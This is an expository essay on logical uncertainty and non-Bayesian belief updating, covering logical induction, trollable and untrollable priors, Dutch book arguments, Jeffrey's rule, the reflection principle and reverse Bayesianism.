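An agent may know the law of its universe, the starting state and its own location, but still be unable to work out what the law predicts, as in the Game of Life. It then can't weigh the law against rival hypotheses. Suppose the law is deterministic and has a prior probability of 1/1000, and the rest goes to the hypothesis that every observation is a fair coin flip. After 20 observations, the odds are about 1,050 to 1 in favour of the law if all its predictions were right, but its probability is zero if even one prediction was wrong. The agent can't tell which applies without calculating what the law predicts.

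If the agent treats each prediction it can't compute as a coin flip, both hypotheses give the observations the same probability. The law's weight then stays at 1/1000 forever, so the agent gets no benefit from realizability even though it holds.

Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. Standard probability theory rules this out by assuming logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes.

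### Savage's digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem with a bet on a remote digit of pi. Suppose a ticket costs 90 cents and pays $10 if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. Nobody can compute that digit, and most people would give a 7 a probability of one in ten, so the ticket seems worth buying. But the digit is mathematically fixed, so if it isn't a 7, the buyer has accepted a bet that loses in every logically possible world.

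This is a very small Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together lose money whatever happens. A standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that it protects people from Dutch books. To get that protection here, the buyer would have to compute the digit before buying, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) attribute the problem to the law of probability that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of that digit as that 1 + 1 = 2.

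Mathematicians use probabilities even for questions whose answers are already fixed, such as whether a particular number is prime. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about one in 230.

I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Hacking responded to Savage by proposing weaker rules, under which an implication constrains a person's probabilities only once they have proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that these rules don't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane suggest measuring how incoherent a person's beliefs are, instead of only asking whether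 they are coherent. A person could then make their beliefs less incoherent by thinking, even if they never became omniscient.

In 1983 Daniel Garber approached the problem through the history of science. Astronomers knew about the odd drift of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory explained it. The drift was already certain, so conditioning on it could not raise the probability of any theory, yet it counted as strong evidence for Einstein's. Garber suggested that physicists had learned a different fact, that the theory *implied* the drift.

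The philosopher David Corfield gave a numerical example in a comment on Yuan's article. A student derives a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The right formula must pass this test, and the student had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass. Passing therefore had a probability of 60 per cent, and the student's confidence rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent.

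The student already knew the area of the ring and learned only what the formula implied. The calculation works because the student had given a 40 per cent probability to the formula failing the test, even though that failure was logically impossible. So a learner of this kind must have beliefs that break some laws of logic, but presumably not all of them.

### Why a computable prior can't respect all of arithmetic

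Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is a theorem if it follows from the axioms, and refutable if its negation does. Suppose a program computes a probability for every sentence about whole numbers, giving 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence.

Someone could then write a second program that refers to itself by quining and uses the first program to compute the probability of the sentence "this program outputs 1" to within 0.1. If the result is above one half, it outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. Either way it halts, and its steps give a proof of what it output. If it outputs 0, the sentence is refutable but has a probability of at least 0.4. If it outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem but has a probability of at most 0.6. The first program therefore gets at least one sentence wrong. This is the same construction as Putnam's adversarial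 sequence, with a sentence of arithmetic in place of the next symbol.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove a stronger version. It covers every function that gives theorems a probability of 1 and adds the probabilities of incompatible sentences, even if a program can only approximate the function from one side. If the function were computable, a program could go through all the sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything kept so far. This would produce a complete, consistent set of answers to every question of arithmetic, which is impossible for a program by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

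Some functions of this kind, such as the reflective oracle, are limit-computable, but Mercier and colleagues consider these useless for finite reasoners, who can never tell how close an approximation is.

A similar argument shows that realizability fails. Suppose a computable prior gave positive weight to a complete hypothesis about arithmetic, one that answers every question, and that this hypothesis was consistent with the axioms. After hearing enough of its answers, the learner would give it more than two thirds of the remaining weight. A program could then find each further answer by checking which one the learner thought more likely. Gödel again rules out such a program, so every such hypothesis must have zero weight. The learner's log loss on the correct answers therefore grows without limit.

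A learner that generalises perfectly is even harder to achieve. Under a condition that the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, the probability that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n even numbers above 2 are. Mercier and colleagues prove that any function that meets this condition and respects the axioms gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0. A theorem of Alfred Tarski's implies that no formula of arithmetic can even define such a function.

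### Trolling a mathematician

One could ask only that the learner respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check. Under these rules, "A and B" can't be more probable than A, but the learner may fail to recognize that a general law implies its instances. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) presents a theorem about what can happen when such a learner conditions on proofs. The simplest version, which is mainly Garrabrant's, assumes that the learner's prior is computable, obeys those rules and gives no theorem a probability of zero.

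A troll wants to lower a reasoner's belief in an undecided sentence A, and he may show her only theorems. He first finds a theorem B to which she gives a probability of at most one half, given A. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise her probabilities given A would be above one half for every theorem and below one half for every refutable sentence. They would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which the self-referring program shows nothing computable can do.

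The troll then proves "A implies B" to her, which is a theorem because B is a theorem. Suppose she gives probabilities of 1/4 to "A and B", 1/4 to "A and not B", and 1/2 to "not A". The proof rules out only "A and not B", which leaves 1/4 for A against 1/2 for its negation. The odds on A have halved, and its probability has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. Similarly, some people come to doubt the axiom of choice when they hear that it lets one cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

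Her new beliefs meet the same conditions as the old ones, so the troll can repeat the trick without ever lying to her. Ten proofs of this kind lower her probability for A from 50 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. He can then prove sentences of the form "not A implies B", which halve the odds on "not A". Twenty of these raise her probability for A above 99.9 per cent. If A is a sentence that the axioms can't decide, he can go on forever. If A is a theorem, he can still keep her nearly certain that it is false until she sees its proof.

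Before the troll starts, she is certain that her beliefs will converge, as every Bayesian is. But whenever she gives A a probability of at least 1/2, she gives the troll's next theorem, "A implies B", a probability of at most 3/4. He shows her infinitely many such theorems, so her prior gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. The two-coin learner's beliefs also swing forever because its prior leaves out the truth, although nobody chooses the data in that case.

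Demski first considered a mathematician who conditions on B being *provable*. Her beliefs are consistent with a logic of provability that a program can decide, and she accepts that whatever is provable is true. He hoped this would make her respond to each proof as her earlier self would have wanted. The halving trick still works on her, but on a somewhat different range of sentences.

The troll needs a lot of computing power, because he has to search through theorems and check the mathematician's probability for each. Demski worries less about trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves. A mathematician who chooses which proofs to look for next may choose a misleading order by accident, and the theory doesn't identify a safe order.

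### A prior over the order of proofs

The mathematician in these examples ignores how the proofs reached her. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that takes this into account. Under this prior, the mathematician believes that theorems come to light through a random process. Every sentence has a positive weight, and the weights sum to one. The process draws sentences at random according to their weights and discards any that contradict the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Her probability for A is the chance that A appears somewhere on the resulting list. When B is the fifth theorem she sees, she conditions on "the fifth sentence is B" instead of just on B.

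Suppose A and its negation each have a weight of 0.01. Until the proofs settle A, either could be the next sentence, so the probability of A stays between 0.01 and 0.99, whatever the troll shows her. Proving that A implies some obscure B barely lowers the probability of A, because the proof counts against A only if "not B" comes up before A does, and obscure sentences have tiny weights.

Her beliefs also converge. Take a finite set of sentences that contains A and its negation and has all but 0.0001 of the total weight. These sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some point new proofs rule out no more of them. From then on, a new proof can affect A only through sentences outside the set. A or its negation is about 200 times as likely to come up next as a sentence from outside the set, so the probability of A can change by only about half a percentage point.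 A larger set gives a smaller margin. The beliefs she converges to depend on which theorems she eventually sees, but not on their order, and if she sees all of them, those beliefs are consistent with arithmetic.

This protection is weak for most sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and for the rest the bounds allow swings from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent before the beliefs settle. All but finitely many sentences may swing across any range one chooses, however wide. It also seems arbitrary to protect "this program outputs 0 on input 5" better than the same claim about input 5,000,000, but the weights have to shrink somewhere. And because the weights are fixed, seeing a thousand theorems of one kind doesn't lead her to expect another of that kind.

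### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that publishes a new list of probabilities every day instead of conditioning a fixed prior on proofs. They treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means that anyone may buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process adds a few theorems to a list each day. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

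The customers are traders, programs that use the prices so far to compute what to buy and sell. An efficient trader's computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 and makes 50 cents every day after that.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true, but don't prove either one. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process has listed "one or the other is true", the shares together are worth at least $10.

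*Logical Induction* defines exploitation by valuing a trader's holdings in every way consistent with the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books, because the reasoner may lose money to anyone who knows more logic, as long as no efficient strategy with limited risk can win without limit.

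Such a reasoner exists, and a program can compute its prices. The proof needs one restriction on the traders, which is that their orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would be safe. A continuous trader has to buy less and less as the price approaches some point, and beyond that point starts to sell. At the point itself it does nothing. (The reflective oracle handled the contrary program similarly, with a probability of exactly one half.)

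For any single trader, some list of prices leaves it with no profitable trade. If we raise the price of whatever the trader buys and lower the price of whatever it sells, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices is left unchanged. At those prices, the trader either does nothing, or buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money.

The next step combines all the efficient traders into one. On day n, the combined trader simulates the first n of them, limits how much each can lose, and adds up their orders with weights small enough to keep the total risk finite. If any of them could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The inductor therefore sets each day's prices to limit the combined trader's profit to a tiny amount, small enough that the sum of these amounts over all days is finite.

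### What logical inductors learn

Each result is proved by describing a trader who would get rich if the result were false. Suppose the price of a sentence kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back forever. A trader who bought one share at each low and sold it at the next high would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never risk more than 40 cents. The price must therefore converge. The existence theorem covers every computable order of proofs, so a troll who chooses such an order cannot keep the prices swinging forever, because that would make some trader rich.

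In the limit the prices are also consistent with every theorem, but a reasoner could achieve that by giving every sentence a probability of zero until someone proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues care more about the prices before the proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day, but the first takes one day to prove, the second ten, the third a hundred, and so on up to a billion days for the tenth and longer for those after it. If the price of each day's theorem kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. So from some day on, the inductor is nearly certain of each theorem on the day the program writes it down.

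The same reasoning covers statistical patterns. If no efficient program can predict the late digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Prices also become calibrated, because if shares that cost about 30 cents paid out 80 per cent of the time, a trader who bought them would gain about 50 cents on each, on average. But the trader's risk is limited, so it can't keep buying shares that haven't been settled. The guarantee against systematic bias therefore depends on proofs arriving reasonably quickly.

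Because the inductor is computable, it has beliefs about its own prices. It learns to estimate its current prices accurately, and the price of the sentence about its own price approaches 50 cents. It also learns to trust its later beliefs. On late enough days, its probability for a sentence, given that it will price that sentence above 70 cents in a year, is at least about 70 per cent.

An inductor could help the agent that knows the law of its universe but can't run it. The agent needs probabilities for sentences such as "the law predicts a 1 at step n". If there is an efficient way to predict whether these sentences are true, the inductor's prices eventually reflect it, even if nobody can prove that it works. The agent can then begin to count the law's correct predictions in its favor. If there is no efficient way, the prices approach the overall frequency of ones. Like the relative bound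 on a Bayes mixture's log loss, this guarantee compares the inductor with a pool of rivals, none of which has to be right. But the inductor has to simulate those rivals, so it needs more computing power than any of them.

Yuan's readers debated whether this captures how mathematicians form hunches, which often come from an analogy between two fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that if an efficient program can generate two series of sentences that are usually true or false together, the inductor will learn to use each to predict the other. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies fit such a neat form.

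### What logical induction costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Every day it must simulate more traders and find prices at which none of them has a profitable strategy. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but gives no quick way to find them, and the algorithm searches by trial and error. With only 100 sentences, priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of prices.

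The guarantees also put no useful limit on how long an inductor's prices can stay wrong. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, and no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of days of bad prices. An inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first million days and still satisfy every theorem above. The paper's algorithm does better than that, but its known rates of convergence are poor.

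The inductor also can't generalise in Gaifman's sense. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms don't imply this in general. On a late enough day n, the inductor is nearly certain that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, but its probability that this holds for every input need not approach 1. In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computable process can approach beliefs that together generalise in this way, are coherent even in a weak sense, and avoid extreme probabilities for sentences that the axioms leave open.

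Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. For example, a person who is offered a bet on a digit of pi has to decide whether the digit is worth computing. A logical inductor receives whatever the deductive process produces next and cannot direct that process towards the question at hand.

### Work since 2016

Ten years later, the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as an answer to logical uncertainty. It discusses programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a fixed budget that the other program will cooperate. The search either finds a proof or doesn't, and an unfamiliar program may be too complicated for any proof within the budget. A logical inductor's price for "the other program cooperates" would give a player a degree of confidence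 while the search continues.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) works toward a heuristic estimator, which would take a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments about it, and derive an estimate from those arguments. A logical inductor instead relies on methods that have predicted well so far, whatever their reasons. The paper continues 2022 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who asked whether anyone could make reasoning from informal arguments precise. The approach depends on the conjecture that every mathematical fact has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it, so that none is a mere coincidence.

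Mercier and colleagues are still looking for a single computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest spreading belief over "impossible worlds", which may contain contradictions. The reasoner would only have to become certain of B after learning both A and "A implies B", and would not have to know every theorem in advance.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued in 2026 that discussions of logical omniscience often ignore the central problem. A chess player may know how every piece can move and still not see that the opponent is about to checkmate them. When someone explains the threat move by move, the player learns nothing new from any single step. Schwarz says the player had all the information but had not put it into a form they could act on. He thinks explaining such failures requires a model of how agents store and retrieve what they know, whereas many authors only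 describe the resulting pattern of belief.

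## Updates that are not conditioning on evidence

Schwarz's chess player notices the checkmate without learning anything new about the board. Bayes' rule does not describe this kind of change. It applies only under certain conditions, and an agent that is small compared with its world often has good reason to change its beliefs when those conditions don't hold.

### What conditioning requires

When an agent conditions on E, its new probability for any statement A is its old probability of A given E:

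new P(A) = old P(A | E) = old P(A and E) / old P(E)

Conditioning on E makes E certain. It also leaves all probabilities given E unchanged, a property called rigidity. Suppose an agent learns that a fair die has landed on an even number. The probability of a six given an even number stays at 1/3. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3 only because the odd numbers have been ruled out. The formula also requires E to have had a positive probability beforehand. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, adds that the experience must justify certainty in E, "nothing stronger, and nothing else".

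Many sensible changes of belief don't fit this description. An agent that wants to know whether a number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime might start with a probability of one in 230. It then divides the number by each of the 25 primes below 100, finds no factor, and raises the probability to about one in 28. The agent has observed nothing, and a logically omniscient agent would have known the result of every division from the start, so there is nothing new to condition on.

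An agent may also think of a new hypothesis. A mechanic believes that a car won't start because of the battery (probability 0.7) or the fuel (0.3). Then it occurs to her that the starter motor may have failed. She now gives the battery 0.56, the fuel 0.24 and the starter motor 0.2. Conditioning can't produce this change, because the starter motor had no weight in her prior.

An agent's beliefs can also change when it compresses them to save memory. A full joint distribution over rain in ten valleys has 1,023 free parameters, so the agent might store only ten numbers, the probability of rain in each valley, and treat the valleys as independent. Suppose it had believed that two of the valleys, one north and one south, each have rain with probability 1/2 and have the same weather with probability 0.8. Its probability of rain in the south given rain in the north then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although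 it has learned nothing about the weather.

Finally, an agent can learn how reliable its own forecasts are. Suppose it checks 100 forecasts that it made with 90 per cent confidence and finds that only 70 came true. It then sees dark clouds, which would normally lead it to give rain a probability of 0.9, but it gives 0.7 instead. Roush (2017), in *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, states the rule behind this correction: if the objective probability of a statement is y when the agent believes it to degree x, an agent that believes it to degree x should move to y. The agent's probability of rain given dark clouds has changed, so rigidity fails. If its forecasts were independent, the agent's own beliefs gave such a poor record a chance of about one in 40 million. Conditioning on the record would only shift probability between its hypotheses about the weather, all of which may make it overconfident.

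### The Dutch book for conditioning

The best-known argument for conditioning is that an agent that announces any other update rule can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) credits the argument to the philosopher David Lewis, whose proof Paul Teller published in 1973.

Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 1/2 and A given E a probability of 0.6, but its rule is to move to 0.8 for A on learning E. A bookmaker who knows the rule pays the agent 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. If E doesn't happen, they cancel the sale. He also bets 0.1 against E at even odds. Both bets are fair by the agent's present beliefs. If E happens, the agent values the ticket at 0.8, so he sells it back at that price and no longer cares whether A is true. His gains are:

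| | If E happens | If E doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Buying at 0.6 and selling at 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Side bet against E | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.1 |

If the rule lowered the probability of A below 0.6, the bookmaker would sell first and buy later. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that nobody can make a Dutch book of this kind against an agent that obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditioning. Conditioning is therefore the only safe rule to announce, as long as the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and the agent learns exactly one of them.

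That proviso is easy to violate. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, one silver and one copper, and then names a coin that landed heads, choosing at random if both did. An agent that hears "silver" and conditions on "the silver coin landed heads" gives two heads a probability of 1/2. It does the same if it hears "copper". But before the announcement, its probability of two heads given at least one was 1/3. Whenever there is a head to name, the agent will predictably move from 1/3 to 1/2, and a bookmaker can exploit this even though the agent always conditions on something true. The agent's mistake is to ignore how it learned that the coin landed heads. If it conditioned on "the speaker named the silver coin", its probability of two heads would be 1/3. Gallow argues that the Dutch book arguments for conditioning are invalid because the theorems depend on assumptions about what evidence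 the agent might receive.

### What the bookmaker has to know

The bookmaker bought the ticket at 0.6 because he knew the agent's price would rise. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking first pointed out in 1967 that the argument fails without an announced rule. If the agent simply arrives at new beliefs after learning E, and these obey the laws of probability, betting at the new prices doesn't expose it to a sure loss.

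Suppose the agent hasn't decided how it would respond to E and might move to either 0.8 or 0.4. A bookmaker who bought at 0.6 loses 0.2 if he has to sell at 0.4, and one who sold at 0.6 loses 0.2 if he has to buy back at 0.8. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit only if he knows which way the agent will move or can also bet with the agent on the direction.

The argument therefore applies to plans for updating. An agent that plans its response to E should plan to condition on E, but it has no such plan for a hypothesis it hasn't thought of or a calculation it hasn't done.

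### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of belief, radical probabilism, allows updates that are not conditioning on evidence. According to *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022), the theory denies both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief.

Jeffrey's standard example, which Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, also discusses, is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Before looking, an observer gives green a probability of 0.30, blue 0.30 and violet 0.40. After looking, the observer gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. No colour has become certain, so there is nothing in this list to condition on. Jeffrey's rule carries the change over to other beliefs:

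new P(A) = sum over all colours C of new P(C) · old P(A | C)

Suppose a customer will like the cloth with probability 0.8 if it is green, 0.4 if it is blue and 0.2 if it is violet. The probability that she will like it rises from 0.44 before the look to 0.67 afterwards. The rule doesn't require certainty about the colour, but it does require rigidity, which means that the probabilities given each colour don't change. If one colour became certain, the formula would reduce to conditioning.

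Jeffrey's rule can give different results depending on the order of the evidence. In the example of the two valleys, rain in one makes rain in the other more likely. A faint noise from the north leads the agent to set the probability of rain there to 0.6, which raises the south to 0.56. A similar noise from the south then leads it to set the south to 0.6, which raises the north to 0.62. If the noises came in the opposite order, the agent would end with 0.62 for the south and 0.6 for the north. The order matters because each update sets a valley's overall probability to 0.6, including whatever the agent had already inferred from the other valley.

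Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, recommended recording the strength of the evidence instead. Each noise is 3/2 times as likely when its valley is rainy as when it is dry, so the agent multiplies the odds of rain there by 3/2 each time. The probability of rain then ends at 0.66 in both valleys, whichever update comes first. Pearl called this virtual evidence, because the agent uses the ratio without specifying exactly what it observed.

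A Bayesian might say that an observer who is unsure what they saw should condition on the visual experience itself. Jeffrey doubted that any available statement captures "the precise quality" of such an experience. His doubt is plausible for people, but a camera produces a definite list of numbers, and a machine can condition on having received that list even if it doesn't trust the camera. Uncertain perception is therefore a weak reason for a machine to abandon conditioning. Unfinished calculation is a stronger reason, because no list of sensor readings contains the calculation's result.

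### Trusting one's later beliefs

Radical probabilism doesn't permit just any sequence of beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which concerns an agent's opinion of its own later opinions:

P(A | tomorrow I give A probability r) = r

The reflection principle says that an agent that learned today what it will believe tomorrow should already believe it. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, which the earlier numbers illustrate if E is now the statement "tomorrow I give A probability 0.8". An agent that gives E probability 1/2, but gives A only probability 0.6 conditional on E, loses 0.1 on the same three bets.

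Rescorla objects that the bookmaker must know infallibly what the agent believes tomorrow. Suppose the agent moves to 0.8, but the bookmaker wrongly thinks it hasn't and so never sells the ticket back. If A is false, the agent keeps the 0.6 it received for the ticket and wins 0.1 on the side bet, gaining 0.7, so the loss isn't certain. Rescorla also shows that the Dutch book against announced rules other than conditioning still works when people can be mistaken about beliefs.

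Reflection also has convincing exceptions. Someone may know that after several drinks she will be 90 per cent sure she can drive safely, but knowing this should not make her 90 per cent sure now. The principle can fail even for present beliefs. Rescorla cites Roush's example of a witness who is 95 per cent confident that John committed a crime but knows that very confident witnesses tend to be overconfident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* notes that it isn't obvious what could justify setting aside the direct evidence of having seen the culprit up close. A witness who sets it aside is responding to information about people in her position, without having learned anything more about John.

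*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* considers whether the failures of reflection discredit all arguments based on bets made at different times, including Lewis's argument for conditioning. Rachael Briggs had proposed a test to separate the good arguments from the bad. The paper argues that her test requires too much coherence and gives wrong results for some cases of self-doubt.

Skyrms proposed a related requirement, the martingale condition, under which today's probability for a statement must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. A Bayesian's posterior weights meet it automatically. In *Radical Probabilism*, Huttegger (2017) uses both principles to extend the idea of consistent learning to agents whose new information can't be expressed as a statement about observations.

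An agent that violates the martingale condition is also open to a Dutch book. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 today and expects to give it either 0.8 or 0.6 tomorrow, with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. A bookmaker buys a ticket on A from the agent for 0.6. He also sells the agent, for 0.7, a promise to pay tomorrow whatever the agent then thinks a ticket on A is worth. The next day he sells his ticket back to the agent at its new price and uses the proceeds to keep the promise. He has made 0.1 without needing to know what the agent's new probability would be.

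An agent's expected future probability for A can equal its current probability even when its updates are unrelated to A. For example, the agent could toss a fair coin and move from 0.6 to 0.8 on heads or to 0.4 on tails. Reflection rules this out because it would require the agent to give A a probability of 0.8 today if it learned that the coin would move it to 0.8, and this agent would still give 0.6. A good process of thought must therefore avoid predictable drift and also lead to higher probabilities more often when the statement is true.

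### Demski's argument from logical induction

Abram Demski came to radical probabilism from logical induction, and finds it remarkable that Jeffrey reached it without worrying about unfinished calculations. In Demski's version, the gap in the Dutch book argument for conditioning matters because an agent usually can't predict the result of its own thinking without doing the thinking. Even if it follows a fixed program, it may not know how it will respond to a proof, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

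A bookmaker with a faster computer could run the agent's program ahead of time and win. Demski doesn't count this as evidence that the agent is irrational, just as logical induction is defined using only efficient traders.

A logical inductor sets its prices without conditioning, yet its beliefs converge and, if feedback comes quickly enough, become calibrated. Neither guarantee requires realizability. When the true coin was fair, the beliefs of the Bayesian learner that considered only coins with a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of heads neither converged nor became calibrated.

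Some of Demski's readers objected that radical probabilism can't guarantee more than Bayesianism does, because it only removes assumptions from Bayesianism. The extra guarantees come from logical induction's broader standard of exploitation, which, unlike a traditional Dutch book, doesn't require a certain profit. Demski accepted that radical probabilism is only "mostly a generalization" of Bayesianism. The gap in the old argument therefore permits updates other than conditioning but doesn't make them good, since the guarantees come from a particular, impractical algorithm.

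### New hypotheses

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the probabilities of the old ones keep their ratios. The mechanic's new beliefs satisfy this rule, because 0.56 and 0.24 are in the same ratio as 0.7 and 0.3. The name fits because conditioning her new beliefs on "it is the battery or the fuel" would recover the old ones.

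The rule does not determine the 0.2 for the starter motor. Ideally, she would check how well that hypothesis predicts everything she has seen so far, but she may not have kept the details. A learner that stores only its posterior weights no longer has the data it needs to assess a new hypothesis fairly.

Adding hypotheses this way preserves much of the relative bound on log loss. If a new hypothesis gets a weight of 0.2, the mixture loses at most 2.3 bits more than that hypothesis in total over all later observations. The other hypotheses keep four fifths of their weight, which loosens each of their bounds by 0.32 bits. Adding twenty hypotheses at this weight would loosen the original bounds by more than six bits, and the total would grow without limit if the agent kept adding them. But the agent can give later hypotheses less weight. If successive ones get shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so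 on, together they take at most half of an old hypothesis's weight, which loosens its bound by at most one bit. The later hypotheses have looser bounds of their own because they start with smaller weights.

Critics of reverse Bayesianism, including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, have described cases where the old ratios should change. Suppose the mechanic favoured the battery because the headlights looked dim, and then it occurs to her that the headlights may just be dirty. If they are dirty, the dimness is not evidence about the battery, and she considers the battery and the fuel equally likely. If she gives dirty headlights a probability of one half, her probability for the battery falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and her probability for the fuel rises to 0.4. The new possibility weakens her reason for favouring the battery, even though it isn't a rival explanation of why the car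 won't start.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that keeping the ratios isn't a general requirement of rationality, and that there is no general notion of the smallest change when awareness grows. This seems right. The rule works when the new hypotheses have no bearing on how the old ones compare, and the agent has to judge in each case whether that is so.

### When the way of learning matters

Yablo argues that rigidity can fail even when an agent becomes certain of something it had considered all along. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin. Someone who has bet on three heads learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. Conditioning raises the probability of three heads from 1/8 to (1/8)/(3/4), or 1/6.

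This is correct if a sign merely announces that Al and Betty didn't both get tails. But suppose the gambler sees one of their two coins land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, while the other is still in the air. The two unseen results are independent, so the probability of three heads is 1/4. In both cases he becomes certain that Al and Betty didn't both get tails, but the right probability depends on how he learned it.

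A Bayesian will reply that the gambler's real evidence is "the coin on the left landed heads", and that conditioning on this gives 1/4. Yablo accepts that one can usually find a richer statement that gives the right answer, but regards many of these accounts as just-so stories. In harder cases the statement would have to describe the lighting, the timing and the apparent trustworthiness of the source, and the gambler would have to know in advance what each combination implied about the coins.

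A patient with a painful ankle gives "sprained" and "broken" a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. The doctor says the ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". That statement is true exactly when "sprained" is true, so conditioning on its content leaves the probability of "broken" at 1/2, but most patients would start to worry about a break.

Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, distributes probability over the facts the source may have been responding to. If the doctor is equally likely to have detected only the sprain, which leaves the probability of a break at ½, or both a sprain and a break, the probability of a break becomes ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 3/4. Like Jeffrey's rule, active conditioning takes its weights from outside, and it doesn't explain why they should be equal. A Bayesian can again condition on the doctor's choice of words, as with the coin named aloud,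 but then needs a view on how doctors choose their words. Yablo's examples are best read as showing how much a prior must contain before conditioning gives sensible results.

### Conditioning in a larger space

The Bayesian's replies suggest a general defence, which is that all of these changes may be conditioning in a larger space of possibilities that includes the agent's own calculations, memories and errors.

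Formally, such an update can almost always be treated as conditioning on an added statement. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) discusses agents that update as if the evidence had already had a probability. In the cloth example, the added statement e has probability 0.7 if the cloth is green, 0.25 if it is blue and 0.0375 if it is violet. Conditioning on e changes the probabilities of green, blue and violet from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to exactly 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The same construction works for any change in a finite list of probabilities, as long as no probability rises from zero.

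Virtual evidence can describe nearly any change in belief, so it explains very little. When the agent saved memory by treating the valleys as independent, its beliefs changed as if it had learned something four times as likely when their weather differs as when it matches, though it had learned no such thing. The likelihoods are calculated by comparing the beliefs before and after the change, so the agent can't use them to decide what to believe next. Demski makes the same observation about logical inductors, whose price changes can always be written as virtual evidence once the new prices are known.

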